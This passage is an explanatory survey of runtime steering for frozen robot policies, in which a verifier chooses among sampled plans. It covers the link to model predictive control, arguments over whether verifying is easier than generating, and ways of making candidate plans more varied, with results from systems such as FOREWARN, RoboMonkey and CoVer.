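# Steering a frozen robot policy at runtime by sampling plans and selecting among them with a verifier

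## What is runtime policy steering, and which failures is it meant to fix?

Runtime policy steering changes what a trained robot does while it works, without retraining it. A robot's policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many recent policies are generative, so they can produce different plans for the same scene. In steering, the system samples several plans from the policy, a separate verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Most of the research so far concerns robot arms that handle household objects.

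In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) instructed a robot arm to pick up a cup of water from a table and serve it to a guest. They had trained the arm's policy by imitation learning: people operated the arm by remote control, and a model learned to reproduce the recorded movements. The gripper took the cup by the handle in 50 of the 100 demonstrations and by the rim, touching the inside of the cup, in the other 50. The policy learned both grasps. Either one lifts the cup, but the rim grasp is unsuitable for serving because it can put the gripper in the guest's water. Without steering, the arm followed the instruction in 30% of 20 trials.

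Researchers call each distinct way of doing a task a behaviour mode. Generative policies learn the distribution of demonstrated movements and draw one sample from it, whereas a model that averaged the demonstrations would send the gripper to a useless point between the handle and the rim. The cup robot had a diffusion policy, a type of generative policy described in *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026). In training, random noise corrupts a demonstrated movement and the network learns to estimate that noise. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains. Different starting noise can produce a different movement, so with the same picture of the cup, the robot may reach for the handle on one run and the rim on the next.

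The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of low-level actions produced at once. In *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025), each action for the robot arms consists of seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The robots ran on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Both VLAs and small diffusion policies can serve as the base policy, the frozen model that supplies the plans.

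Wu and colleagues argue that failures like the one with the cup are often poor evidence of what the policy can do. The policy can produce the handle grasp, but it puts too much probability on the other one. If that is right, the problem is how the policy chooses between grasps, and collecting more demonstrations is an expensive way to fix it.

If each plan independently has a chance q of being right, then at least one of K plans is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, which is 88% for q = 0.3 and six plans. Extra plans help less in real scenes, because some scenes are easy and others nearly hopeless, and more samples make little difference to either. The measured gains are still sometimes large. Sun and colleagues report that a diffusion policy for a simulated threading task succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts, while at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 88.6% of starting positions.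 In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a policy 16 times in each of 720 simulated kitchen scenes. A single run succeeded in 64.3% of the scenes, and at least one of the 16 runs succeeded in 77.4%. For setting up a coffee mug, the figures were 20.0% and 63.3%.

These numbers are for whole attempts, each with a fresh start, but a robot that has just spilled water can't start over. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tested single decisions. They restored the simulator to 48 recorded moments, tried 16 candidates at each, and let the same policy finish the task. A randomly chosen candidate led to success 68.9% of the time, and the best available one 79.2%. Choosing the best candidate therefore raised the success rate by about ten percentage points in this test, but the practical scoring methods in the study achieved little of that gain.

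### Three kinds of failure

In many failures, the robot attempts the right action but executes it imprecisely. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) reports three examples from a real arm controlled by Octo, an open-source policy for many tasks: the gripper grasped a slippery plastic pepper at a bad point and the pepper slid out, it released a mushroom before reaching a cloth, and it held a piece of sushi for too long, until the arm drifted and the sushi fell outside the pot. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar problem in simulation, where the arm kept hitting the wall of a basket on its way to drop an eggplant in. A slightly different movement would have worked in each case, and sampling the policy repeatedly produces such variations.

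The gripper in the drinking water is a different kind of failure, because the movement may be competent and still not fit the context or the user's wish. When Wu and colleagues told the robot that the handle was covered with oil, the rim became the correct grasp. They did the same with a bag of chips. Squeezing the middle gives a secure hold but may crush the chips, so the right grasp depends on which of the two the user cares about. Steering seems most natural for these cases, because the demonstrations contain plenty of both kinds of grasp. Sometimes the instruction is ambiguous. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) told an arm to "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins, one for clean cups and one for dirty cups. Sampling more plans can't reveal which bin the user meant, so the robot has to ask.

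Selection cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks. If the policy has never learned to fit a block into a particular hole, all K plans may miss, and picking the best of them will not help. It can even do harm, since Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy found that an uncalibrated verifier with only bad plans to choose from may pick one instead of stopping the robot. Wu and colleagues list a sufficiently competent base policy among the assumptions of their method. Selection can help with imprecise execution and unsuitable behaviour, but a missing skill calls for new training data or a person's help.

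You can't tell from a single failed attempt which kind of failure it was. In the kitchen simulations, the policy moved an object from the counter to a cabinet on the first run in 19 of 30 scenes (63.3%). In the other 11 scenes, all sixteen runs failed, so the success rate was still 63.3% after sixteen runs. The policy could evidently put things into cabinets, but not from those 11 starting points.

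A policy that never succeeds at a task may still have the skill it needs. OpenVLA, the VLA that Kwok and colleagues steered, never put a banana into a yellow basket on its own, yet they list the task among those where steering helped substantially. One plausible reason is that steering acts on every choice in a task, and a policy that gets each choice right fairly often may almost never get them all right. Their system also adds random variation to the sampled actions, so its candidates can include actions the policy did not produce.

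### The basic loop

Nearly all the systems run some version of the same cycle:

1. The robot observes the scene through its cameras and reads the position of its own arm and gripper. The user's instruction is part of the input as well.
2. The base policy generates K candidates for this one observation. With a diffusion policy, that means K different draws of noise.
3. The verifier scores every candidate, or compares them and picks one.
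4. The robot executes the chosen candidate, or the first part of it. Taking the one with the highest score is called best-of-K selection.
5. The robot observes what has happened and returns to step 2 with the new observation.

A verifier here is any model, rule or person outside the base policy that scores the candidates or chooses among them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier more broadly as a mapping from a context (the observations and the goal) and a candidate to a score, which may be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution. Some verifiers evaluate only the planned movement, while others first need a prediction of its outcome.

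Systems differ in how much motion they judge at a time. Nakamoto and colleagues select one action per cycle. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) argues for judging whole action chunks, because one check then covers many steps and because it is hard to tell from a single instant of motion where a behaviour is heading. *DiVeR* (2026) applies the same scheme to VLAs, again with chunks. The kitchen policy predicted 32 actions, executed 16 and planned again, while the arm with the two bins used its verifier only twice in the whole task. Frequent cycles give more chances to correct a poor choice, but they require more checks and cannot help after a failure such as dropping the cup.

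### What "frozen" means

The base policy is frozen, meaning that steering does not change its weights. Nakamoto and colleagues' method does not require access to the weights and works with any policy that can return several samples for one observation, including one available only through an online interface. They used a single verifier to steer five different policies.

Steering can still require training, even though the policy itself stays frozen. For each task, Wu and colleagues collected 250 real-world runs, including failures, in addition to the 100 demonstrations, and used them to train a world model, which predicts the results of a planned movement. Their verifier was a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and answers in text, and they fine-tuned it on handwritten descriptions of the robot's behaviour. The world model and verifier therefore needed more robot data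 than the policy they steered. Nakamoto and colleagues trained their verifier on two existing collections with about 175,000 recorded episodes between them. Kwok and colleagues generated 20 million comparisons between pairs of actions without human labelling, by checking which action in each pair was closer to what the demonstrator had done. This extra work is easier to justify when one verifier serves many tasks or policies, as the general-purpose ones do. A few methods avoid most of it. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) trains no separate value function and compares the samples with one another, with the previous plan, and with the output of a weaker policy.

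A policy that is frozen during steering can still be updated later. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* describes a system that records its successful steered runs and later fine-tunes the policy on them. The decision to steer can also affect how the policy is originally trained. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026), some single-task diffusion policies had become almost deterministic, so the K sampled plans were nearly identical and choosing the best one made little difference. The researchers stopped training those policies early to get more varied plans, accepting that the policies might be weaker.

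### Where the idea came from

Choosing among sampled actions predates its use on real robots. One earlier use was in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Such systems train a value function to estimate how much reward will follow an action, but the estimates can be badly wrong for actions that are not in the log. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called this extrapolation error and proposed staying close to the logged actions. Its algorithm, BCQ, samples actions from a generative model of the log, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) dropped the adjustment in *EMaQ*, which samples N actions and executes the one with the highest estimated value. This is already the steering loop, with a value function as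 the verifier. They found that surprisingly small changes to the original behaviour were enough for good performance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) used a closely related procedure called "selecting-from-behavior-candidates".

The other line of work came from language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each school-level maths problem. A second model, trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, ranked them, and the top one was returned. This improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Part of the appeal was that checking a solution should be easier than producing one, an argument that writers on robot steering have repeated since. But unlike a maths answer, a robot's choice changes the scene in which it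 must make the next one, and Nakamoto and colleagues considered it an open question whether re-ranking would still work in that setting.

SayCan applied scoring to robots at the level of whole skills, each described in words. It used a value function to rate each skill by whether the robot could carry it out in the current scene. The ratings helped decide which skill to use next but did not change the movements within a skill.

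Re-ranking of low-level actions reached real robots in 2024. In August, Liu and colleagues published a method that favours samples consistent with the previous plan, because a policy trained on both left- and right-handed demonstrators may jitter between the two styles when it samples afresh at every moment. Within months, Nakamoto and colleagues followed with a method that uses a learned value function, which they tested on a real arm. At about the same time, another group used human interaction instead of a verifier to select the wanted behaviour.

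Systems built on VLMs came next. In June 2025 Wu and colleagues presented FOREWARN, the system behind the cup experiment, at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. RoboMonkey appeared the same month and was framed as test-time scaling, a language-model term for using more computation when a model runs instead of training it more. *ParallelWorld* (2026) places RoboMonkey in a line of work that runs from early language-model verifiers to several later robot systems, including RoVer, which scores and refines candidate actions, and TACO, which uses a lightweight verifier to pick reliable action chunks. By late 2026 the literature used "policy steering", "best-of-N", "inference-time verification" and "test-time scaling" for largely the same loop.

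## How does control theory describe it as prediction followed by verification?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard engineering method for choosing actions by predicting their consequences, and Wu and colleagues treat policy steering as a version of it. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of water across a table to a guest. Many times a second, an MPC controller measures the current state and uses a model of the arm and the water to predict what various sequences of motor commands would do over the next second or two. It assigns each predicted motion a penalty for things like tilting the cup or ending far from the guest. Then it sends the first command of the sequence with the lowest penalty to the motors, discards the rest and starts again. Because each round begins with a new measurement, the controller can correct the errors of its last prediction before they build up.

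Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic problem in roughly this form:

minimise c(x_0, u_0) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N), where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

Here x_0 is the measured state, u_k is the command at step k, f is the model, c is the cost of one step, and N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller predicts. V estimates the total cost after the horizon. With a short horizon and a poor V, the controller may avoid spilling for two seconds but end in a posture from which a spill is unavoidable.

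### The steering objective

In steering, the choice is between a handful of plans from the base policy. Wu and colleagues write the aim as follows:

choose the plan a in {a_1, …, a_K} that maximises E[R(O; ℓ)], where O ~ P(· | o, a)

The symbol o is the robot's current observation, made up of its camera images and the position of its arm and gripper. Each a_i is a plan drawn independently from the base policy. In the cup experiment, a plan had 64 steps, a little over four seconds of movement. O is the sequence of observations the robot would receive while carrying out the plan. The same plan can turn out differently each time, so P(· | o, a) gives the probability of each possible sequence, and the tilde means O is drawn from that distribution. ℓ is the task in words, such as "Serve the cup of water to the guest". R is the reward, a number that measures how well the observations fit the task,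 and E averages the reward over all possible sequences, weighted by their probability.

Prediction uses P to work out what the cameras would show if the robot carried out the plan. Verification uses R to judge whether those observations amount to serving the water properly. MPC usually takes P from physics and R from a formula an engineer has written. Both are hard to obtain for a gripper squeezing a bag of chips, so FOREWARN uses a learned world model for P and a VLM for R.

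Other components can fill the same two roles. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) steers a VLA that writes its next step in words before it moves. Its system, SEAL, samples ten action sequences, runs each in its own copy of the simulator, and shows a VLM the final image from each. The reward is 1 if the image shows the written step completed and 0 if not. The robot executes the first sequence that gets a 1; no other candidate could score higher under this reward. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy take the average over outcome narrations, which are sentences describing each candidate's predicted outcome, and add a "none of the above" option to the K candidates.

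The steering objective has no counterpart to V. It rewards only what happens during the plan, so a grasp that looks good after four seconds counts as good even if the arm cannot serve the cup from that position. A VLM might consider this, but the formula doesn't require it to. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy reduce the problem by predicting further ahead, because the outcomes of very short action chunks often look alike to the verifier. Their policy generates a chunk, the world model predicts the resulting images, and the policy continues from the last predicted image.

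### Searching anywhere, or only among the policy's plans

Among the usual methods of MPC, steering most resembles random shooting, which draws command sequences at random, simulates each one and picks the one that scores best. *PA-MPPI* (2025), a paper on drone navigation, describes random shooting as simple but largely inefficient. It is inefficient because the space of possible plans is so large. Wu and colleagues represent each step of a plan by seven numbers for the gripper's position and orientation, so a 64-step plan has 448 numbers. Random values would make the arm twitch and would almost never bring it to the handle of a cup.

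Better methods use the scores to improve the next round of samples. The cross-entropy method keeps the cheapest few sequences, fits a new probability distribution to them and samples again from that. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses every sample but gives the cheap ones more weight. As *Sampling at Scale* (2026) sets it out, MPPI starts from one command sequence u and adds random noise ε_k to it to make K variants. It simulates each variant to find its cost J_k and computes the weight

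w_k = exp(−αJ_k) / (exp(−αJ_1) + … + exp(−αJ_K))

and then adds the weighted average of the noise to u. The number α sets how strongly the cheap variants dominate. For two variants with costs of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if α is 1, and about 0.99 and 0.01 if α is 5. After several rounds, either method can arrive at a movement that was in none of the original samples. Best-of-K selection has no such refinement.

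Searching only among the policy's samples has two advantages. The policy learned from people doing the task, so even six candidates may include a good one. Predictions are also more trustworthy for these plans, because FOREWARN's world model learned from similar movements and has little basis for predicting what a very different one would do. An optimiser that can search anywhere tends to find movements whose predicted outcome is good only because the prediction is wrong. BCQ stays close to logged actions to limit this extrapolation error, and choosing among a few familiar plans also leaves less room for it.

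MPPI's weighted average may also blend a handle grasp with a rim grasp, whereas selection returns a single plan unchanged. FOREWARN, however, draws 100 plans, sorts them into six clusters of similar movements and averages each cluster to produce a candidate. These averages should still be sensible movements, though they are not the independent samples that the formula describes.

However, selection can't repair a plan. If all the sampled grasps are a centimetre too far left, MPPI could move them right over a few rounds, but best-of-K selection has to execute one that misses. Wu, Li and colleagues found diminishing returns as they raised K to ten. They attributed this partly to the VLM's mistakes, but more fundamentally to the quality of the policy's proposals.

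### Why the average over outcomes matters

Suppose plan A is a quick grasp that usually works but sometimes knocks the cup over. It earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Plan B is a slow, awkward grasp that earns 0.3 every time. The expected reward of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so B is the better choice. A system that considers only each plan's most likely outcome compares 1 with 0.3 and picks A, which earns 0.5 less than B per decision on average.

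FOREWARN's world model can represent several possible futures, but the system passes only the most likely one to the VLM. This only approximates its objective, and the approximation is worst for plans that usually go well but occasionally go very badly. SEAL also judges each candidate by a single predicted future, but this matters less in its experiments because the prediction comes from a copy of the simulator in which the robot then acts.

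One remedy is to draw several futures for each plan and average their rewards. In the example, a system that draws one random future for A wrongly chooses A 60% of the time. With ten futures, the chance of this mistake falls to about 17%, and with twenty, to about 5%. But with twenty futures for each of six candidates, the VLM would have to evaluate 120 predictions instead of six.

According to Reiter and colleagues, a model that predicts a single next state still leads to optimal decisions if its error in value is the same for every state and action. This error is the difference between the true average value of what follows and the value of the one predicted state. A constant error shifts every score by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. In the example, the order flips because the error is 1.2 for A and zero for B. Models fitted to data in the usual way meet this condition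 when the system is deterministic, and for some smooth problems. They may not meet it when costs or dynamics change abruptly, as they often do in grasping, where a cup may tip over if a fingertip lands slightly off. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* that a model built to predict the most likely future is not necessarily a good basis for decisions.

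Ordinary MPC also often uses a single deterministic prediction. This works because it measures and replans so often that most deviations from the prediction are still small when it responds. A steered robot, however, may move for several seconds before it replans.

### One number for both steps

Some verifiers never predict an observation. They use an action-value function, Q(o, a), which estimates the total future reward if the robot does a now and then continues with its policy. The robot executes the candidate with the highest Q. Training averages over possible futures, so an accurate function would return −0.2 for plan A and 0.3 for plan B without simulating anything. The function also counts rewards that come after the plan ends, which the steering objective leaves out. Reiter and colleagues define MPC's version of this function by fixing the first command and optimising all the later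 ones. The lowest total cost is the value of that first command, and MPC chooses the command with the lowest value.

An action-value function merges prediction and verification into one number, which makes the system less flexible. When Wu and colleagues told their robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the predicted movements remained valid and only the judgement had to change. An action-value function would need to have learned what such an instruction implies. In the SEAL experiments, a learned action-value function tracked progress well on familiar tasks but overestimated it on new combinations of those tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that the function's weak language encoder caused the overestimates, so merging prediction and verification may not be the cause.

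### Guarantees that need a trustworthy model

Engineers value MPC partly because they can prove properties such as stability and recursive feasibility. Stability means that the system settles at its target and returns there after a small disturbance. Recursive feasibility means that if some plan satisfies all the constraints now, there will also be one at every later step.

Controllers commonly secure recursive feasibility by requiring every plan to end in a control-invariant set, a set of states in which the system can remain forever. A simple example is standing still at a safe distance from all obstacles. At the next step, the controller can always fall back on following the rest of the old plan and then staying in the set. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that this guarantee assumes no disturbances or model errors.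 *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that the robot's sensing must match the assumptions.

The steering objective provides none of this. Its world model can be wrong by an unknown amount, and the objective does not require plans to end in a safe state. Each cycle also draws new candidates, so finding an acceptable plan now does not ensure that the next batch will contain one. It would be easy to keep the rest of the old plan as an extra candidate, but that plan would be a reliable fallback only if the original prediction was right.

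A controller that relies on a learned model can still have guarantees. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) obtains them by attaching an error margin δ to each prediction. Each step multiplies the margin by a fixed factor r, which is less than 1, and adds an amount L that covers the model's error, so the margin settles at L / (1 − r). If r is 0.9 and L is one millimetre, the margin settles at ten millimetres, and the controller keeps at least that far from every limit. The method also needs a suitable terminal set and a controller that can keep the system inside it. For steering, L is probably the hardest of these to supply. FOREWARN has no such bound on its predictions of a crumpling bag, and Wu and colleagues trace its main failures to imprecise predictions. A separate safety filter that overrides dangerous commands can restore some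 protection.

### Is verifying easier than generating?

If judging a plan were as hard as producing one, it would be simpler to train a better policy. Wu and colleagues expect judging to be easier to learn, and they cite a tradition that goes back to Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann and Stephen Cook's work on computational complexity. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, but filling in the empty grid may take an hour. Complexity theorists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most believe that the two classes differ. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a checker can always serve as a generator by testing one proposal after another. The difference between checking and generating is therefore the computation that the search requires.

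That claim is about computing time, whereas the claim behind steering is about how much data a system needs to learn. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tried to connect the two, using language models that write summaries. One method trained the model directly on pairs of summaries in which people had preferred one to the other. The second method used the same pairs to train a reward model, which ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and then trained the language model on the best and worst. The second method worked consistently better, although it added no information about people's preferences.

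Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one, and that neural networks learn simpler rules from fewer examples. They found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries almost as well as one the size of the writer. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear wherever judging is no simpler than writing. With two-word summaries, it shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference text. A judge has to know the reference to apply this score, and a writer who knows the reference can simply copy it. These tests make the explanation plausible, but it remains a hypothesis, and they note that the classical theory linking simplicity to the amount of data needed often predicts the behaviour of deep networks badly.

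Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that language models were right more often when judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than when producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test on factual questions that found no such gap, and other tasks on which models generate better than they verify. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a reason why verification can be harder. When many answers are correct, a generator needs to produce only one, while a verifier must handle any borderline case it receives. Robot tasks often have many correct answers too. For example, there are many good ways to pick up a cup.

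The more basic difficulty is that a robot's verifier has to judge something that has not happened yet. Spilled water is easy to see, but it is much harder to tell from a list of gripper positions that water will spill. In the setting of Swamy and colleagues, each new word is added to the text, so the verifier can read the finished summary without predicting anything. Their evidence therefore supports the claim about R but not the claim about P. Even R is not always easy. When Wu and colleagues showed an off-the-shelf VLM images of what had happened, it described the robot's behaviour correctly only 52% of the time.

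The argument is weaker still for action-value functions. Swamy and colleagues show that learning the optimal action-value function amounts to learning the optimal policy, since the policy follows directly from the values. Learning such a verifier therefore takes no less data than learning the policy. The verifier can still be useful if it learned from different data than the policy did, as Nakamoto and colleagues' verifier did.

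Steering can work even where verifying is hard, because the verifier only has to rank the policy's own candidates better than chance. Selection then raises the expected quality of the robot's actions, but doesn't ensure that any particular choice is right. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers which are accurate, need few resources and are hard to exploit exist only in formal domains such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games, which do not include the outcome of a grasp.

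## Where do the candidate plans come from, and do they differ enough?

Even a perfect verifier can't improve the robot's behavior if all the candidate plans are the same. Steering therefore needs a policy that produces usefully different plans for the same scene, and not every policy does.

### How one policy produces different plans

Besides the random starting noise, the standard sampling procedure for a diffusion policy adds a little fresh noise after every denoising step but the last. Many newer VLAs use flow matching instead. A flow policy learns a velocity v for every point in the space of possible action chunks and every time t between 0 and 1. It starts from a random point x_0 and follows

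dx_t/dt = v(x_t, t, c)

where c stands for the camera images and the instruction. The end point, x_1, is the chunk that the robot executes. Nothing random happens along the way, so the same starting point always leads to the same chunk, and K candidates require K starting points.

Other VLAs, including OpenVLA, output an action as a series of tokens, as a language model does with text. An action consists of seven numbers. The range of each number is divided into 256 intervals, and each token stands for one interval. The policy gives each interval a score z_i, and the system picks an interval with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. If two intervals have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, returns the same action every time, so best-of-K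 selection needs a positive temperature. Kwok and colleagues sampled OpenVLA at a temperature of 1 and SpatialVLA, another policy, at 0.5. A higher temperature adds variety, but it also produces more actions that the policy rates as improbable, and these are often poor.

### When the samples are nearly identical

Long training on one task can remove most of this variety, so *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (UF-OPS) stopped training its single-task policies early. Training ended after 350 passes through the demonstrations for policies that receive object positions directly, and after 150 for policies that work from camera images. The policies then performed slightly below previously published results. The experiments compare these early-stopped policies with and without steering, so they don't show whether an early-stopped policy with steering beats a fully trained policy without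 it. The paper reports no such loss of variety in π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks, and steers it as it was.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, describe the same problem in flow policies and call it proposal contraction. Training pairs each demonstrated action with many different draws of starting noise and penalises the policy whenever one of them leads elsewhere. As fine-tuning goes on, the noise matters less and less. They summarise the redundancy with the index

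K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between candidates. If ρ is 0, eight candidates count as eight. If ρ is 0.9, eight candidates count as 1.10 and a thousand count as 1.11. The index measures how similar the movements look, which is not quite the same as how many independent chances of success they offer.

Zhao and colleagues sampled eight chunks for scenes from the training data of RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The chunks were on average 0.091 away from the demonstrated action, and even the closest of the eight was 0.085 away. The policy succeeded in 54.9% of attempts without a verifier, and an oracle verifier choosing among eight candidates raised this to only 57.6%.

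The obvious remedy is to add random noise to the finished actions. Zhao and colleagues tried this on several benchmarks and compared it with Action Dynamic Sampling (ADS), their own change to the training procedure. No verifier was involved, so these success rates reflect the average quality of the candidates:

| Method | Spread of candidates | Success, RoboCasa | Success, WidowX-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
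| Ordinary flow policy | 0.003 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 5% noise | 0.011 | 53.3% | 58.4% |
| 10% noise | 0.025 | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| 20% noise | 0.044 | 39.8% | 55.1% |
| ADS | 0.021 | 56.4% | 62.6% |

Noise made the candidates more varied but worse, much more so on RoboCasa than on the simulated WidowX arm. But a verifier can filter out some of the bad ones. On LIBERO-Plus, another simulated benchmark, adding noise raised the success rate of a policy with RoboMonkey's verifier from 77.6% to 79.4%.

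ADS acts during training, while the policy still has some variety left. At each step, the policy generates several extra chunks from fresh noise. ADS weights each one according to how strongly the learned velocities converge on it, which favours smooth, plausible movements over jittery ones. An additional training term pulls the policy's output towards the chunks with high weights. With ADS, the oracle's success rate on RoboCasa rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. The extra term vanishes once all the chunks coincide, so ADS can't restore variety to a policy that has already collapsed. It also can't be used on a policy that is already frozen.

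### Different movements with the same result

A policy can only keep distinct behaviour modes if the demonstrations contain them, so Wu and colleagues made sure to include several. Besides the two cup grasps, they recorded four ways of putting a fork in a bowl, with 25 demonstrations of each. The arm held the fork by either the tines or the handle, and released it from either high or low.

Sampled plans appear to differ much less on standard benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compares running a flow policy with random starting noise, with the noise set to zero, and with the average of 64 sampled actions. Performance hardly changed, although the average should have failed badly if the policy had been mixing two very different movements. The sampled actions formed no separate clusters in most of the benchmarks, even in symmetric or ambiguous scenes. The study leaves open how far this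 holds for policies trained on many tasks.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) also finds only limited variety of this kind in standard simulation benchmarks. According to the paper, how well flow and diffusion policies preserve distinct modes depends on the Lipschitz constant of the map from noise to action, which is the most the action can change per unit of change in the noise. A policy with two grasps has to switch between them as the noise varies. If its output can only change gradually, some noise values will produce a useless grasp in between.

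Candidates that look different may still lead to the same result. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) restored a simulator to 263 moments in RoboCasa tasks. At each moment, they executed eight candidates from Cosmos Policy, a robot policy built on a video model, and let the same policy finish the task. They ran each candidate twice. At 82% of the moments, all 16 attempts ended the same way, although the candidates at those moments were no more alike than at the others.

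At 20 of the other 48 moments, Liu and colleagues found one candidate that succeeded both times and another that failed both times. Randomly shuffling the outcomes would produce about 15 such moments, so much of the apparent difference between plans may have been luck. They tested one strong policy on one benchmark, and outcomes could well differ more between candidates with a weaker policy or a more delicate task. Still, measuring the distance between movements can't establish that the candidates differ enough, because a verifier can only help if some would succeed where others fail.

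### Widening and tidying the set

The simplest way to get more candidates is to sample the policy repeatedly. Every candidate then stays close to what the policy has learned, but each one requires another run. If the samples are tightly clustered, extra runs mostly produce more plans like the ones already sampled.

RoboMonkey turns a few samples from the policy into a larger set of candidate actions. On the real robot, Kwok and colleagues drew five actions from OpenVLA and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the six numbers that shift and rotate the gripper. They then drew 16 candidates from that distribution, which takes almost no computation. In simulation they tried five or nine initial samples and 8, 16 or 32 candidates, and reported the best result for each task, which probably overstates the method's performance a little.

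A Gaussian has a single peak, so it suits small corrections to one movement better than a choice between two different movements. Suppose three of the five samples move the gripper 10 mm to the left and two move it 10 mm to the right. The fitted Gaussian is centred 2 mm to the left, and about 45% of the candidates drawn from it move the gripper less than 6 mm either way, although none of the samples did. The verifier may reject these candidates, but they still take up places in the candidate set.

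The seventh number, which opens or closes the gripper, is either 0 or 1, so RoboMonkey sets it by majority vote among the initial samples. All 16 candidates then share the same gripper command. This prevents a stray sample from dropping the object, but it also means the verifier can't correct a gripper command that the policy usually gets wrong. For example, if the policy closes the gripper at the right moment with probability 0.3, at least one of five samples will be right 83% of the time, but a majority will be right only 16% of the time.

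CoVer, a later system from an overlapping group of researchers, varies the instruction. VLAs are often sensitive to wording, so rephrasing an instruction can change the movement considerably. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM examined the scene and wrote eight versions of the instruction before the robot moved. The policy then generated five action chunks for each version, for 40 candidates in total. One rephrasing of "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter" was "Place the blue can on the yellow plate", which uses plainer words and names visible colours.

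But a rephrasing can also change the task. One of the VLM's rephrasings of an instruction to put a zucchini on a patterned cloth was "Place the zucchini upright on the plate." When the researchers used one randomly chosen rephrasing throughout each simulated task, the success rate for putting an eggplant in a basket rose from 74% to 78%, but block stacking fell from 17% to 1%. CoVer guards against this by scoring every candidate against the user's original instruction. It first picks the phrasing whose five candidates have the highest average score, and then the best of those five. It can therefore reject an excellent candidate if the other four from the same phrasing score poorly.

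In FOREWARN, Wu and colleagues reduce 100 sampled plans to six candidates. A large sample is more likely to include rare behaviour modes. A mode that the policy produces 5% of the time has a 26% chance of appearing among six samples and a 99% chance of appearing among 100. Grouping similar plans can then give the rare mode its own candidate, even if few of the samples show it.

The paper describes this reduction in two incompatible ways. The main text describes non-maximum suppression, which usually keeps the top-ranked sample, discards others close to it, and repeats with the rest, so every remaining plan is one the policy produced. The appendix describes K-means clustering with dynamic time warping, which compares movements after stretching or compressing them in time, so that a slow and a fast handle grasp count as similar. The system then uses the average of each cluster as the plan,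 rather than one of the policy's own samples.

Averaging a cluster that contains both handle and rim grasps would blend them. Six clusters should usually be enough to keep two grasps apart, but K-means can also split variants of the common movement across several clusters and group rarer movements together. Averaging can also fail for orientation. The plans describe orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and reversing all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. Averaging the two versions gives zero, which describes no orientation, so the signs have to be aligned first. Using the sampled plan nearest each cluster's centre instead of the average would avoid both problems.

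### How the error falls with more candidates

For RoboMonkey, Kwok and colleagues also measured how much a larger set of candidates could help in principle. They took 1,000 random states from Bridge V2, a collection of more than 40,000 recorded runs of a WidowX arm in 24 environments. For each state they generated 10,000 actions in each of three ways: repeatedly sampling the policy, fitting a Gaussian to just four samples and drawing from it, and choosing tokens uniformly at random without the policy. They then calculated the normalised root mean squared error between each action and the one the human demonstrator had taken. An oracle verifier always chose the action with the smallest error.

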